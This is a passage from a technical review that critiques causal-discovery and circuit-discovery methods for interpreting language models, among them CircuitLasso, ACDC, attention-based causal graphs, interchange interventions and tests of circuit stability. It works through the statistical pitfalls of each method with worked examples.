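A score of 5.65 would be good evidence if the features had been set to zero inside GPT-2. By the paper's own equation, they were set to zero in the fitted linear model. (This objection and the ones that follow are not the authors' own, except where credited to them.) Removing feature i from a linear model changes its prediction for feature j by the weight wᵢⱼ times the activation of i, so the effect of removing i is

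Δᵢ = (average weight of i's outgoing edges) × (total activation of i over the 300 questions).

This score depends only on the table and the fitted weights, not on a new run of GPT-2, so it can't detect a false edge. If an edge from Y to Z is due only to a hidden common cause, removing Y from the fitted model still changes the model's prediction for Z.

The score also depends heavily on features without outgoing edges. A random feature with no outgoing edges has an effect of zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. The formula then caps the ratio at 10. Meherab and colleagues report that most random features have no outgoing edges and that many ratios reach the cap. Suppose 52% of features have no outgoing edges and the rest all have the same effect, which is at least 0.01. The score is then 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1, or about 5.7, although the 20 selected features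 have no more influence than any other feature with an outgoing edge.

The paper describes the capped score as a lower bound. It suggests drawing the random features only from those with outgoing edges. This would fix the problem, but the score would still measure effects in the fitted model.

The random baseline is hard to reconcile with these graphs. If half the features have no outgoing edges and the rest have equal effects, comparing two random features gives 0 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 2.75. The reported baseline is 1.032 ± 0.034 for all three datasets, even though each has its own graph.

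LogiQA's graph has the highest score, 5.77, and Meherab and colleagues interpret its chain-like shape as consistent with step-by-step deduction. But their histogram of prompt lengths shows almost no words for LogiQA, because the dataset stores the context of each problem in a separate field. If GPT-2 received those prompts, its input lacked most of the text of the logic problems, which makes LogiQA an accidental control.

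### Edges within a single layer

The larger problem is that no feature at layer 12 can cause another feature at layer 12. The autoencoder computes all 256 in parallel from the same vector. If a researcher changes one inside the network, the effects begin at layer 13. Averaging over tokens doesn't change this, because the network also computes the layer-12 vectors at different positions in parallel.

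All 226 to 260 edges in each graph are therefore false as claims about causation within the layer, though the dependences behind them may well be real. Two features can rise and fall together because the same words in the question, or the same computation in an earlier layer, drive both. This is the hidden common cause again, so recording 30,000 questions instead of 300 would only make the false edges more consistent.

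More charitably, an edge from A to B might summarise an earlier computation. Perhaps the network computes A in layer 5 and uses it to compute B in layer 9, and both are still present at layer 12. But layer-12 activations alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a common cause. Testing it would require suppressing A at layer 5 and checking whether B still appears at layer 12. Meherab and colleagues list the restriction to one layer among their limitations, along with the linear model, the use of a single small network and the simplified baselines.

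The autoencoder itself adds dependence between features. Exactly 13 features are active on every question, so one can turn on only if another turns off. Among 256 interchangeable features, this produces a correlation of −1/255 between any two on/off states, which is too weak to matter. But if twelve features are active on every question and the last place is filled by one of three others, each equally likely, any two of those three have a correlation of −0.5. GPT-2 has no such limit, so an edge that results from it describes the autoencoder rather than GPT-2.

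The fit itself also leaves room for error:

- **Chance.** With 300 rows, two unrelated features of equal variance typically get a weight of around ±0.06 before the sparsity penalty shrinks it. The score counts any weight above 0.01 as an edge.
- **Direction.** The paper does not mention standardising the features. Without that step, minimising squared error favours arrows into the features with more variance, as in the example with centimetres and metres.
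- **Loops.** The loop penalty ends at about 0.0005, which the authors treat as zero. A pair of features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 would produce the same value.

Meherab and colleagues provide evidence that the score is stable. Its standard deviation over all 15 runs was 0.63, much smaller than its lead over the baselines. The score changed little when they varied the sparsity penalty from 0.005 to 0.05, and it fell to 4.2 when they removed the loop penalty. But they don't report the stability of individual edges, which can be much less stable than the score, as PC's arrows on the yeast data were.

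The fall to 4.2 doesn't show that the directions are right either, because without a loop penalty, two related features can each have an edge to the other. Fewer features then lack outgoing edges, so fewer ratios reach the cap.

### Taking direction from the layer order

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that rules out edges within a layer from the start. It uses the lasso to predict each component of a network (a neuron, an attention head or an SAE feature) from components that the network computes earlier. It needs only one ordinary run of the network per prompt.

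Yin and colleagues claim less than Meherab and colleagues do. They say that CircuitLasso recovers a "dependency skeleton" and that its weights should be used only to rank edges, not to measure causal effects. They also point out that a network's activations are deterministic, so the error term in their regressions is whatever a linear model fails to capture, not random noise. They do not appeal to theorems that would guarantee recovery of the true graph.

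Within a single run of the network, a later layer cannot influence an earlier one. Fixing the layer order in advance therefore eliminates reversed arrows between layers, loops, and false colliders like those PC draws in noise. It also distinguishes between Markov equivalent graphs. If A, B and C are in layers 3, 4 and 5, the order is enough to choose A → B → C over A ← B → C, because the second would need an arrow from layer 4 to layer 3.

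Yin and colleagues argue that the fixed order also protects CircuitLasso from the criticism that NOTEARS infers directions from variances. They are right about directions, but a component's scale can still affect which edges appear. They standardise the predictors but do not mention standardising the component being predicted, and without that the same penalty is weaker for components with more variance.

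### A shared cause in an earlier layer

Layer order does not remove false edges caused by a shared upstream cause. Suppose a feature U in layer 8 drives Y in layer 9 and Z in layer 10, each with a strength of 0.6, and Y has no effect on Z. Y and Z then have a correlation of 0.36. The order rules out Z → Y but allows Y → Z, and whether CircuitLasso draws this edge depends on what else is in the regression:

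| Predictors of Z besides Y | Weight of Y → Z without a penalty |
|---|---|
| U itself | 0 |
| a copy of U in layer 9, with a reliability of 0.8 | 0.10 |
| nothing related to U | 0.36 |

For neurons and attention heads, CircuitLasso includes all earlier components, so U is available if the researcher recorded it. For SAE features, it uses only one earlier layer at a time. The residual stream carries information from layer 8 to layer 9, so layer 9 probably contains a copy of U. But an SAE reconstructs each layer imperfectly, and the error acts like measurement noise. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that both the residual stream and the SAE error violate the assumption of no unmeasured causes.

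One of their own circuits seems to contain such an edge. When applied to GPT-2 small on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the method linked a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. In that case, the common cause is the text itself, which no ordering of the layers can account for. Prompts in which the two kinds of words occur independently would remove this source of correlation.

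They also describe one path as anti-causal because it runs from a layer-8 feature for eating to a layer-9 feature for hunger, whereas people get hungry before they eat. The path may still be correct, since the graph describes the network, and a network may well use the word "ate" to infer hunger.

### CircuitLasso on known circuits

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known because researchers trained the networks to implement them. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, and with a more accurate version called EAP-ig. Across 16 synthetic networks and one real task, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per case, while EAP-ig took 49 and EAP took 34.

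Their results for the 16 synthetic networks also make it possible to calculate how an empty graph would have scored. These are averages per network:

| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.34 |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.08 |
| Empty graph | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 |

About three-quarters of the edges that CircuitLasso returned were correct, the same as for EAP-ig, but CircuitLasso found only 43% of the true edges, compared with 50% for EAP-ig. On two of the 16 networks, an empty graph would have beaten every method. CircuitLasso therefore does about as well as methods based on interventions, as the paper claims, but this is a low standard on these networks. Most of the circuits have only two or three edges, so a single error makes a large difference to the scores.

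The benchmark result also doesn't carry over to SAE features, which have no known circuit to compare against. The CoLA study uses 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. If none of the features were related to a given target, about 1,600 would still pass a correlation test at α = 0.05. The lasso penalty has to filter these out, and the benchmark doesn't show how well it does so at this scale.

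Yin and colleagues also removed features from the CoLA circuits. On standard measures, these circuits performed as well as those from SHIFT, a method based on interventions. In another experiment, they used their method to find gender-related features in Pythia-70M, a small language model that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. Removing these features raised accuracy on balanced data from 62% to 90.5%. SHIFT reached 88.5% but took about seven times as long. These experiments support the choice of features but provide little evidence about the edges. Yin and colleagues present the second experiment only as a demonstration of usefulness.

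### Correlations across the tokens of one prompt

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from a single prompt. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asks for the capital of China. For each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the method takes the SAE features that are among the five strongest at any token. It draws an edge between two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. It also drops features that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in a large body of text. The connected groups that remain are candidates for concepts such as "China" or relations such as "capital city".

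Each row of this table is a token, and a prompt like this one has only about thirty. The rows are not independent samples, because the network computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it, and this prompt repeats the same sentence pattern four times. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than the number of tokens, as with autocorrelated time series.

For sparse features, the effective sample size can be as small as one. If two features each fire only once, both on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one fires. The second feature may depend on the first, or both may respond to the word independently. Even a correlation threshold of 0.9 does not separate these cases.

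Deng and colleagues then tested the groups in the network itself by setting all the features in a group to zero while the network ran and measuring how much its prediction for the next word changed. Usually only two or three groups had a large effect. Removing the China group changed the network's most likely answer from Beijing to Madrid, which is still a capital but not China's.

In a further test, they removed one group and amplified another to see whether the network would give the answer that fits the new group. They used differently worded prompts from those that had produced the groups, and succeeded at these rates:

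| What they replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the concept (China → Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| the relation (capital → language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for countries and translation are strong evidence that the groups influence the network's answers. They do not confirm the edges within a group, because the researchers removed or amplified all its features together. A feature that is in the China group only because it fires on the same token as the others would pass this test too. The graph here is a way to choose what to test, and a false edge does limited harm as long as nobody reads it as a causal claim.

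### Discovery on attention matrices

The studies described so far treat features or neurons as variables. Two papers from Intel Labs treat the tokens of a single sequence as variables and try to infer which tokens cause which others. They use the attention matrix A of a transformer's last layer. Row i of A contains token i's attention weights over the tokens in the sequence, and these weights sum to 1. The layer multiplies A by V, a matrix with one row of values per token, to produce its output.

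*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) calculates the covariance between the outputs of different tokens as A C Aᵀ, where A is the attention matrix and C is the covariance between the tokens' values. It then assumes that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated, which leaves AAᵀ. The outputs of two tokens are therefore correlated to the extent that the tokens attend to the same tokens. If one token divides its attention equally between the first and second tokens, and another between the second and third, the correlation between their outputs is 0.5. An algorithm related to FCI then tests partial correlations and returns a graph that allows for hidden common causes.

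The closest thing to a sample here is the set of columns of V. Each column contains one number per token, and the papers treat it as one observation of all the variables. This differs from an ordinary sample in three ways, none of which the papers discuss:

- **The columns are not random draws.** They are fixed projections that the network learned in training. Running the same sequence again gives the same columns, so there is no sampling variation for a p-value to describe.
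- **The method does not use them.** Once the values of different tokens are assumed to be uncorrelated, only A remains. The authors justify this assumption with the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about the distribution of sums and does not make two tokens uncorrelated. If a sentence contains the same word twice, the two sets of values may be nearly identical.
- **The sample size is arbitrary.** Fisher's z needs a number of rows n, and neither paper gives one. Suppose two tokens have a correlation of 0.2. With n = 64, a common number of value columns in one attention head, z is 1.6 and the edge disappears at α = 0.01. With n = 768, the width of a small model, z is 5.6 and the edge stays.

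Collecting more sequences would not help either, because the method assumes that each sequence has its own causal graph. A layer also has several attention heads, each with its own matrix, and the method returns a separate graph for each head. A layer with eight heads can therefore produce eight different graphs for one sequence.

Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is in the class their method returns, assuming that a causal model generated each sequence and that the last attention matrix captures that model's structure. They say that errors in the network's predictions and in the independence tests can cause mistakes, and they expect both kinds of error to shrink as networks improve. But a network can predict well without storing the causes of a text in its last attention layer.

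The method can help explain a network's output. When the network classifies a film review as negative, the program uses the graph to find small sets of words that may be responsible. It deletes each set from the review, runs the network again and stops at the first set that changes the classification. For reviews of 60 tokens, it needed to delete an average of 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that search by attention weight alone. The graph therefore helps the search, but the causal evidence comes from deleting the words. Every explanation that the program returns passes this test by design.

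### Attention in Othello and chess

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to GPT models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This orders the variables, as layers do for CircuitLasso, so an arrow cannot point from a later token to an earlier one. But two moves in a game can still look related because both depend on a third.

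Rohekar and colleagues used networks that had learned to predict moves from real games of Othello and chess, and tested them on random sequences of legal moves. They calculated a confidence score for each graph by taking the entropy (a measure of spread) of the p-values above α and subtracting the entropy of those below it. The networks were more likely to suggest a legal next move when the score was high. In one experiment, the difference in scores between legal and illegal moves was significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. When the researchers used only unconditional tests, which hold no other variables fixed, the difference was significant only at 20 moves. Conditional tests therefore add information that the pairwise correlations lack.

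They also switched off attention heads in the running network. Removing the heads with the lowest confidence scores did less harm to the network's ability to make legal moves than removing those with the highest. This is a real intervention, and it shows that the score identifies heads that matter, but not that these heads contain a causal graph. The p-values come entirely from the attention weights, so the score might just reflect how sharply a head focuses on a few moves. Ranking the heads by sharpness and repeating the experiment would test this.

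The graphs could also be checked against the rules of Othello, which determine which earlier moves made a later one possible. Rohekar and colleagues show one game in which the graph for the first four moves matches the rules. To find out whether that example is typical, one could count the false and missed edges over all 1,000 test games and compare the counts with those for random graphs that respect the order of the moves.

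## Which failures remain when the network can be intervened on

Most claims about mechanisms inside a network rest on interventions, like the one that changed a model's answer from Beijing to Madrid, rather than on correlations between recorded activations. Interventions remove most of the problems described so far. But the results still vary with the prompts a researcher uses, and different mechanisms can pass the same tests no matter how many prompts are used.

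### Which assumptions a network satisfies

Someone who runs PC on a table of patients has to make several assumptions that the table can't confirm. Someone who studies a network can check most of them or make them true:

| Assumption in causal discovery | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence | True by construction, because each activation is a fixed function of the activations it reads |
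| No unmeasured common causes | The researcher can record every activation and chooses the input |
| Rows are independent draws from one unchanging process | The weights stay fixed, and new prompts are cheap |
| No measurement error | The computer stores each activation, though SAE features reconstruct it imperfectly |
| The test suits the form of the relation | The researcher reruns the network and reads off the effect, whatever its form |
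| The data determine the arrows | The architecture fixes every direction |
| Effects do not hide one another (faithfulness) | Can still fail |

In the earlier example, a feature U drives both Y in layer 9 and Z in layer 10. A researcher can quickly show that Y does not affect Z by replacing Y with its value from another prompt and seeing that Z stays the same. The researcher doesn't need a p-value, because the same prompt always produces the same activations.

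*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the general case that experiments can test claims about a network's structure as rigorously as any claim in science. Researchers can measure and change a network's smallest parts with perfect precision, which they cannot do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

However, the known graph doesn't explain much. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 edges between its components, all of them real. A researcher wants to know which few matter for a particular behaviour and what they compute. This requires a cut-off for what "matters" and a way to match activations with concepts, neither of which the architecture provides.

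### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. It treats both as causal models. An alignment assigns a set of activations to each variable in the algorithm and maps the values of those activations to values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on the aligned activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

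Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁), whether the second pair matches (Y₂), and whether Y₁ equals Y₂.

To test whether four particular neurons hold Y₁, the researcher performs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False.
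2. Run it on a source input, such as (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle), where the first pair does not match.
3. Run the base input again, but give the four neurons the values they had on the source input.

The algorithm now has a mismatch in both pairs, so it predicts True. If the network's answer also changes to True, the swap has succeeded. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

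With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and so 6,561 combinations of base and source. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm and confirmed that the network matched the algorithm on every swap, including those that changed Y₁ and Y₂ together.

A score below 100% has to be compared with a baseline. If the four neurons had no effect on the output, the network would keep its original answer. The algorithm predicts that same answer whenever the first pairs of the base and source both match or both don't. This happens 5/9 of the time for random inputs, so irrelevant neurons would score 56%.

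This test catches false edges that correlations would not reveal. Suppose an algorithm includes an arrow from Y to Z when both depend only on U. According to its graph, swapping Y should change Z, but in the network Z stays the same. The score will fall if, according to the graph, the change in Z should also have affected the answer.

### How ACDC prunes a network

Interchange interventions require a proposed algorithm. Circuit discovery usually starts before there is one, by searching for the edges that matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this search.

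One of their examples is a task called Greater-Than. GPT-2 small receives prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. Each prompt has a corrupted counterpart that gives no reason to avoid any two-digit ending. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Start with every edge, and work backwards from the output.
2. At each component, replace the value carried by one incoming edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
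3. Measure how much this moves the network's predictions away from the original ones, using the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) averaged over the prompts.
4. Delete the edge permanently if the average rises by less than a threshold τ. Then try the next edge.

Like ACDC, PC starts with every edge and deletes those that fall below a threshold, and in both algorithms each deletion affects later tests. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which ACDC's result depended on the order in which it tried the edges. PC's threshold for a correlation gets smaller as the sample grows, whereas ACDC's threshold, τ, does not depend on the number of prompts.

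On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This shows that ACDC can reproduce the manual procedure. But the manual procedure also relied on patching, so the two could share the same errors.

Networks compiled from a known program provide a more independent test. On two of these, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at any positive τ when it replaced them with zeros. The network and the behaviour were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the replacement values.

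### What a threshold decides

Suppose that removing an edge changes the output by an amount that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher averages this effect over some prompts and keeps the edge if the average is above 0.02 or below −0.02. The chance of keeping it depends on its average effect over all possible prompts:

| Prompts | True average 0 | True average 0.01 | True average 0.03 |
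|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 26% | 76% |
| 100 | 5% | 16% | 84% |
| 500 | almost never | 1% | 99% |
| 5,000 | almost never | almost never | almost always |

If all 32,000 edges had a true average of zero, about 5,000 would pass with 50 prompts, and probably none with 500. ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it makes the predictions worse, so with the same numbers it would let through half as many, or 8% of the edges with 50 prompts. Using more prompts removes these false edges, whereas PC at a fixed α still finds noise edges with more data.

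The edges in the first column help on some prompts and hurt on others, so a small set of prompts can make their net effect look positive or negative. An edge with no effect could never pass, because removing it would not change the output on any prompt.

In a trained network, most edges probably have some small average effect. Once there are enough prompts, the threshold sorts edges by whether their effect is above 0.02, rather than by whether they are real. With 5,000 prompts, an edge with a real effect of 0.01 will almost certainly be left out of the circuit, even though a hundred such edges could change the output by 1 if their effects add up.

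A missing edge therefore means the effect was smaller than τ, not that there was none. The number of edges in a circuit also means little without the value of τ, because a researcher can make the circuit larger or smaller by changing τ.

### How much discovered circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits change with the prompts and settings. The experiments cover GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

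When the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small was computed exactly, one prompt at a time, it typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. This variation is manageable, since averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of only about 5% of the average effect. But when edge attribution patching (EAP) estimated the effects from gradients, the variation often exceeded the average. Even small errors can move edges near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

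They then ran EAP-ig on many versions of each dataset. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard index). Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement, 100 times | 0.56 | 0.44 |
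| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. New datasets changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is odd because a new dataset should vary at least as much as a resampled one. The third row leaves out subject–verb agreement, so its averages are not strictly comparable with the others.

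The choice of settings had larger effects. On the Greater-Than task, EAP-ig found a circuit of 28 edges in one of the Llama models. With a different way of combining scores and different replacement values, it found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, but their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

On IOI, two circuits for the same model shared one edge out of 14. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither described it well. Their small overlap doesn't show that good circuits would differ as much.

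Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### Which variation matters

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) divides the variation into three kinds and draws a different conclusion about each.

The CEAP paper attributes part of the variation between samples of prompts to the way EAP-ig scores edges. EAP-ig moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the original one and averages the gradient over the steps. CEAP instead weights each step by how far the activation moves during it.

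The weights can change which activation ranks higher. Suppose an activation equals t³ as t goes from 0 to 1, and adds its square to the output. Its true contribution is 1, but EAP-ig gives it a score of 0.5 because it weights all steps equally, including the early ones, where the activation barely moves and the gradient is near zero. A second activation whose contribution rises in a straight line to 0.8 would get 0.8 and rank above it. CEAP gives the correct scores, 1 and 0.8.

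Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-ig on four random samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-ig's or more, with similar accuracy. This kind of variation therefore comes partly from estimation error, which better methods can reduce.

Even with better scoring, circuits still vary with the phrasing of the prompt. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small's subject–verb task, the circuits formed two clear groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. The model seems to use different edges for what a person would call the same task.

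The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts in the table does not necessarily contradict this, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, and they averaged scores over whole datasets. An average over a fixed mixture of templates can be stable even if it does not describe any individual template.

Wu and colleagues consider the third kind of failure largely benign. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour well on average but score very badly on individual prompts. The usual score divides the circuit's error by the size of the full model's effect. An error of 0.02 gives a score of 0.04 when the model's effect is 0.5, but a score of 20 when the effect is 0.001. In their data, the worst scores came mostly from prompts where the model's effect was close to zero.

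### Circuits with a stability guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a guarantee against changes in the data. The method works with any discovery algorithm, which it runs on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In the usual settings for image models, each example has a 0.6 probability of being dropped from a given run. A component enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of runs, allowing for sampling error.

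Suppose someone then replaces one example. In 60% of runs that example was going to be dropped anyway, so the replacement changes nothing. Even if it reversed the result in all the other runs, the component's share could fall by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%. That is still a majority. In general, the guarantee covers

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

changes, rounded down, where p is the probability of dropping an example and τ is here the required share of runs. These settings give r = 1. Dropping 99% of the examples raises r to 59, but each run then sees only one example in a hundred.

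This argument shows only that a component stays above 50%, not that it stays above 95%. Repeating the procedure on the edited data could therefore leave out a component that the original run had certified.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. For GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, they needed 75% fewer edges to get every answer right. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, they raised accuracy on standard photographs from 83% to 95%. On one set of difficult photographs, they reached 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full network.

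Those last figures show a problem with the measure. The circuit for crocodiles was tested only on images of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that is right far more often than the network it came from does not describe how that network usually gets its answer.

The guarantee also covers only stability, not correctness. In the earlier hidden-gene example, the false edge appeared in nearly every resampled graph, so this kind of vote would have certified it. An artefact that most of the examples share would also win the vote, although Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits reflect the concept and not artefacts of the dataset.

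### Redundant pathways

Some failures remain even with unlimited prompts. Suppose two components each add 1 to a signal, but the next layer caps the total at 1. Removing either component alone leaves the capped total at 1, because the other still supplies the full signal. Removing both reduces it to 0.

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, ACDC deletes the edge of the one it tests first, because removing that edge has no effect. The other edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. Testing them in the opposite order would reverse the result. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and testing more prompts would not favour one over the other. A method that scored each edge by removing it alone would discard both.

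Redundancy resembles the cancellation that misled PC, since in both cases a real cause appears to have no effect. But the two differ in how easily they arise and how a researcher can detect them:

- **Cancellation** requires two opposite effects of almost exactly the same size. In a network, a researcher can expose it by blocking one of the two routes.
- **Redundancy** requires no fine balance. In the example, each component could add any amount above 1 and still hide the effect of removing the other. To expose it, the researcher has to remove both together.

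Testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 512 million experiments, and some behaviours may have three or more backups.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found what looks like redundancy in real language models. The models had to copy a sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed common and rare tokens in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

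The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models use separate mechanisms for common and rare words. Repeated runs on the same band also returned different edges, and when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the edges specific to one band helped on the rest too. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

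They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained six small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by removing components that the two rules relied on different ones. The same procedure found different circuits for the two rules, and the circuits did not work equally well for both. On the Pythia models, the procedure could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. It also did not look for specialised features within a component.

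Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, not just the listed edges, which can hide this problem. In these experiments, doing so raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A researcher who reports edges should test the circuit with only those edges. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs can separate the shared core from arbitrary choices.

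### Different algorithms with perfect scores

Two explanations can also disagree about what the network computes. Suppose a network receives three bits, A, B and C, and outputs whether an odd number of them are 1. At one layer, three activations hold the three bits.

One candidate algorithm first works out whether A and B differ, then compares the result with C. Its intermediate variable can be aligned with the activations for A and B. If a researcher replaces those activations with their values from a source input, the network's answer depends on the source's A and B and the base's C, as the algorithm predicts. Another algorithm starts with B and C instead, and its intermediate variable can be aligned with their activations in the same way. Both algorithms correctly predict the network's answer after the swap for all 64 combinations of base and source, although the network has not yet combined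 any bits at this layer.

Swaps at later layers may rule out one or both algorithms. But at this layer both count as correct abstractions, because the definition only requires an algorithm to predict the effects of interventions, even if other algorithms predict them too.

In a separate 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues looked for cases where several explanations fit equally well by listing every candidate explanation in toy networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that several different circuits, interpretations and alignments could satisfy the current criteria at once. This is a different problem from variation between samples. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits are consistent with there being several equally good explanations but don't prove it, since some of the instability could come from having too few prompts.

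Causal discovery algorithms can represent this kind of ambiguity with a CPDAG. Circuit discovery methods have no comparable output, so papers usually present only one of the circuits that fit.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose the more modest goal of testing whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying that interpretation. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then checks whether the internal representations of one network's variants are closer to each other than to those of the other network's variants. A score near 1 means the method can't distinguish the two networks.

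Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification (IOI). Scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method still relies on those studies to decide which components are safe to change, so an error in a published circuit could affect the score.

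### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Concepts rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers often patch a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a version that rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps the values of some coordinates and rotates back. An optimiser can search for the rotation with the highest interchange accuracy, but it may find a direction that achieves high accuracy only because of the patch.

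Suppose a network classifies sentences as positive (+1) or negative (−1). The signal that determines the answer, w, passes through another part of the network. The layer under study has two neurons. The first, u, also equals +1 or −1 according to the sentiment, but no later layer uses it. The second, v, is 0 on every ordinary sentence, though later layers would respond if it changed. The network's answer is the sign of w + 2v.

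A researcher patches the direction halfway between u and v, using a positive source and a negative base:

| | u | v | w + 2v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative base | −1 | 0 | −1 | negative |
| Positive source | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| Base after patching the direction | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| Base after patching both neurons fully | 1 | 0 | −1 | negative |

Patching changes only the component along the chosen direction, so a difference in u between base and source also changes v. The patch works for every combination of base and source, so it gets a perfect score even though the layer plays no part in the network's ordinary answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023.

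The last row shows a useful check. If patching one direction in a layer has an effect but patching the whole layer does not, the single-direction patch has probably activated a normally dormant pathway. The researcher can also compare the patched activations with those on ordinary inputs. Here the patch sets v to 1, a value it never takes on ordinary inputs.

### What a mechanism claim can mean

Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter. Many take the realist view that a network has a definite mechanism for a task and that experiments can find it. Conmy and colleagues, for example, judge a method by whether it finds the subgraph that corresponds to the network's underlying algorithm.

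A realist can reply that much of the variation comes from poor estimates, and that CEAP and voting over subsets reduce it. The shared core in the Pythia models also suggests that circuits with different edges can describe one mechanism. The variation between phrasings is harder to explain this way. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would preserve the idea of one mechanism per task but make the tasks much narrower.

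Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think the main problem is that claims go beyond their evidence. They distinguish three levels of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association.** Some activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often it refuses on the tested prompts.
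- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

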